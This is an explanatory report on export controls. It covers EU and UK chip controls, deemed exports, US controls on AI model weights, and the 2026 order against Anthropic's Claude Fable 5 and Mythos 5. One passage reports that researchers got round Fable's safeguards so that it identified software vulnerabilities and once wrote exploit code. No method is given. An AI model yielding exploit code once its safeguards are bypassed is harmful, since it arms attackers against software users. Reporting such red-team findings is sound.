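In September 2025 the European Commission added chipmaking and testing equipment, integrated circuits and quantum technologies to the common list. The Commission normally copies changes that the international regimes have agreed unanimously, but this time it included controls that Russia had blocked in Wassenaar, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". Three Covington lawyers, Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, explain this departure in their February 2026 survey of EU policy for Dow Jones Risk Journal, which is free in full on the firm's website.

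The legal basis was Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation, which lets the Commission update the list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted. The Commission treated the blocked controls as such commitments, although Wassenaar had never formally adopted them. Ghebregergis and colleagues describe this bold reading of the article without discussing whether it would survive a court challenge.

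The article covers AI only briefly. It predicts that further EU controls on AI, advanced chips, quantum technologies and biotechnology will remain high on the agenda in 2026, and says a planned review of the regulation may lead to faster ways for the EU to act on its own. It doesn't tell companies how to prepare. A compliance manager could learn from it where policy is heading, but would need to check the list to find out whether a product now requires a licence.

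Britain has taken a similar route, introducing national controls on some chip production equipment. *International Unilateral Export Controls*, from Wolf's law firm Akin, attributes these controls largely to Russian vetoes in Wassenaar. In November 2025 the British government put forward a further update to match international commitments and the recent EU changes, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual Use List* (2025).

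Wolf and Weinstein were therefore right that Russia would stop the old regimes from keeping up with technology. They were too pessimistic about informal cooperation, which has lasted without a new organisation. But it works best for items that nearly all Wassenaar members want to control everywhere, and the allies have not agreed how far to go against China.

### Other articles on allied countries

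WorldECR has covered allied controls regularly, but most of the articles are behind the paywall. The dates of issues 112 and 115 in this table are estimated from their issue numbers.

| Date | Headline | Free to read |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (issue 108) | "Changing times, changing policies: recent developments in Japan's economic security regulations" | Headline |
| June 2022 (issue 110) | "Exploring the EU Dual-Use Regulation as a model for third countries" | Headline |
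| September 2022 (issue 112) | "Adaptation and change in export controls: a Korean perspective" | Headline |
| Around the end of 2022 (issue 115) | "Update on UK's NSIA: Nexperia's acquisition of Newport Wafer Fab blocked" | Headline |
| Late 2024 | "Can India cash in on semiconductors?" | Headline |
| February 2025 | "Semiconductor export controls: EU and Japanese regimes in review" | Opening lines |

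The Japanese article, which the law firm Nishimura & Asahi lists on its website, is *Recent developments in Japan's economic security regulations* (2022), by three of its lawyers, Nakajima, Ohwada and Yoshii. It came out more than a year before Japan's controls on chipmaking tools, so it is at most background to them. The British item covers an investment case, in which the government used its National Security and Investment Act to make a Chinese-owned company give up a Welsh chip factory.

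WorldECR's closest article on allied chip controls is *Semiconductor export controls* (February 2025). The free preview covers only the civilian and military uses of chips and governments' economic and security concerns about them. The rest presumably compares the European and Japanese rules.

### Foreign staff and deemed exports

European law has no exact equivalent of the American deemed export, but WorldECR has twice examined how close it comes. The first article, *A rose by any other name?* (October 2022), states in its headline that controls of this kind are taking shape in the EU. Only the opening is free to read, and it introduces deemed exports as traditionally an American idea.

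The second, *Employment of third-country nationals* (Esser and Baetzel, 2025), from issue 139, is free in full on KPMG's website. It explains when a German employer needs a licence to share technical knowledge with a foreign colleague. Under Article 8 of the Dual-Use Regulation, help given inside the EU can need a licence if the recipient lives outside the EU and is only in the EU temporarily. The help must also relate to a listed item and to a use in weapons of mass destruction, missiles that deliver them, or the military of a country under an arms embargo.

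German law goes further, treating people as foreigners for this purpose if their residence in Germany is limited to five years or less. The rule therefore depends mainly on where someone lives and for how long, rather than on their nationality. Esser and Baetzel give the example of an Iranian who has lived in Germany for over six years on temporary permits and has not been back to Iran, and whose work shows no sign of being meant for use there. In that case, neither the German rule nor the EU's Iran sanctions would require a licence. In California, showing controlled technology to an Iranian on a temporary visa would normally count as an export to Iran, however long that person had lived in the state.

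Esser and Baetzel recommend more caution with Chinese guest scientists than the law requires. China is not under an arms embargo for the purposes of Article 8, so the military-use rule does not cover technical help to these scientists. But research on AI or quantum computing could still help the Chinese military, so the two advise employers to check which projects a visitor will work on as well as who the visitor is.

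## What has it published on controls on AI models?

Of the known WorldECR articles, *Threat, tool, object* (2024) by Roland Stein, a trade lawyer in Berlin, deals most directly with AI itself rather than the chips that run it. It came out on 23 December with the subtitle "where AI and export controls converge". Only the title and opening lines are free to read, and there seems to be no free copy elsewhere.

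According to those lines, some people are excited by AI's "potential as a compliance tool", while others are concerned with how to control it. A compliance manager buying AI software to screen customers or to work out which control list covers a product would mainly want to know whether the software is reliable. A company that develops AI needs to know whether the law lets it share its models with people abroad. WorldECR covers both subjects, so a headline about AI may concern either. Its December 2024 contents list includes "Artificial intelligence and its potential as a compliance tool", which may be Stein's article under another title.

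### Early articles on controlling AI

In March 2020, about a year after issue 76 reported on the US consultation about emerging technologies, WorldECR published *US issues first unilateral export control on AI software* (Hassoun, Hanke and colleagues, 2020). Only the headline and first lines are free. The control, which BIS had introduced that January, covered certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. An exporter could check whether its product matched the description. A general-purpose model is harder to describe this way, because the same model can write a poem or find a security flaw.

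WorldECR's undated news item *Time is ripe for 'digitalisation of export controls'* reports a different idea, put forward by Microsoft and OpenAI. They wanted sensitive technology to contain digital safeguards that would prevent harmful uses and still allow beneficial ones. Some of the compliance work would then be built into the controlled product. Safeguards of this kind were central to the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

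The fullest free article is *Regulating AI* (2023), from WorldECR's sister publication, Export Compliance Manager. In it, Stephanie Siegmann of the law firm Hinckley Allen explains how rules that don't mention AI can still cover it. For example, the US Munitions List, which sets out the items covered by separate American rules on weapons, does not mention AI, but it includes flight controls that let drones fly as a swarm, and these depend on AI.

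Siegmann also discusses the "catch-all" provisions of the EAR, which depend on the buyer or the intended use and can apply to unlisted items. For example, an exporter generally needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use an item to develop nuclear weapons. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Catch-All Rules as Solution to AI Export Controls* reports that Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, who proposed a new export control regime in issue 109, wanted to use catch-all controls for large language models such as GPT-4. BIS would then not have to define a dangerous model in advance. But these controls often depend on what the exporter knows, and a company with millions of users knows little about most of its users.

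### Why model weights are hard to fit into export law

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If a developer sends the weights to a customer abroad, export law can treat them much like a blueprint. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls.

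Weights are much easier to copy than a machine, though. A toolmaker that ships a lithography system to the wrong factory can refuse to service it, but a copy of the weights works without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The EAR generally don't apply to published software and technology, and once the file is on the internet, there is no single exporter who could apply for a licence.

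Customers of the other models never receive the weights. They send a prompt to the developer's servers and get a reply. Export law deals with separate transfers of an identifiable item, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, so it doesn't easily fit a service that people can use at any time from anywhere.

In advisory opinions on similar services in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, but the bill was still pending that June.

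| What happens | Is it an export under US law? |
|---|---|
| A developer sends a controlled model's weights to a customer abroad | Yes |
| A developer in California gives them to an employee who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | Generally outside the EAR |
| A customer abroad sends prompts to a model on an American server | No, according to BIS's earlier opinions, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated it as one |

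### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS introduced the first control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Neither WorldECR nor Dow Jones Risk Journal has a publicly traceable article on this rule or on the 2026 order against Anthropic, though either may have covered them behind its paywall. The closest traceable article is WorldECR's *'Overly stringent' export controls eroding US AI lead* (2025), whose free opening is about chips.

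The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers don't publish the weights. It initially applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. At its full speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, an Nvidia H200 chip would take roughly 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them would take about four months, though real training runs are slower.

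The rule exempted weights that were freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. It therefore restricted models that their developers already had commercial reasons to guard, but not equally powerful models that people could download. It also did not require a licence for customers who only sent prompts to a model. But the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, warned cloud companies to look out for customers from certain countries who wanted help training a model above the threshold.

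Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". BIS formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, where it confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Until then, the control on weights had stayed in the regulations without practical effect.

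### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first use of export controls against named AI models came during those 18 months. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

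The Anthropic order took effect at once, without a published rule, like the April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20. BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking tools about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes this practice and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

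The order required a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein notes that it could have shut out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but objected to the recall of a product used by "hundreds of millions of people".

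| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign persons; withdrawn from all users | Licence required for foreign persons; withdrawn from all users |
| 26 June | No change | No licence required for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Order lifted | Order lifted |
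| 1 July | Access restored | Access restored |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the order on 30 June. Miller (2026) reported it the same day in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the government more access to future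 models before their release.

Hoefer identifies the policy choice behind this argument. The government could control only models that let an adversary do something other available models don't, which would favour Anthropic. Or it could control any model with a dangerous ability, on the grounds that nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. The second approach is easier to administer, but it could apply to nearly every advanced model.

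The hardest part of complying with such an order may be finding out where a company uses the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a sales platform or coding tool may send requests to the model automatically. A foreign employee could then be using a controlled model without knowing it.

### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

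Some lawyers thought the government had a reasonable case. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use item they are meant to cover. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal authority "plausible" and suggested that a model's replies might be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a reply could contain such information about a tool for cyberattacks. But Rozenshtein doubted that remote use of a model is an export. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would therefore have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

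The main objection is that customers receive replies, not the model. Within the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government might answer that foreign companies can train a rival model on large numbers of replies, a method called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes recover source code from the version a computer runs, yet the EAR don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

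The essay also answers Rozenshtein's point about the models' replies. It notes that the letter named the two models but no particular replies, and did not say which controlled items the replies would help anyone develop.

The order's worldwide scope is also hard to justify under section 744.22. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a risk involving foreign military intelligence, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person "without precedent". Unlike section 744.22, the provision on emerging technologies has no list of countries, so it probably gave the government a better argument for a worldwide order. But the provision does not settle whether using a model remotely is an export.

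Another objection is that the EAR exclude software that is already widely available, as Fable was. This objection is weaker because it seems to conflict with the argument that customers never receive the model. If nobody outside Anthropic had a copy, it is hard to say that the company had published one.

On balance, the critics are more persuasive about ordinary customers. The government has a stronger case about foreign employees who can handle the weights directly, because giving them the file looks much more like a release.

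No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

At a congressional hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) also reported his warning that BIS can restrict new models if their developers ignore the president's June 2026 executive order, which calls for a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to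 everyone.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control once it has decided which technical features of a model concern it. BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list where it put the image-analysis software in 2020. Developers would then know before releasing a model whether they need a licence.
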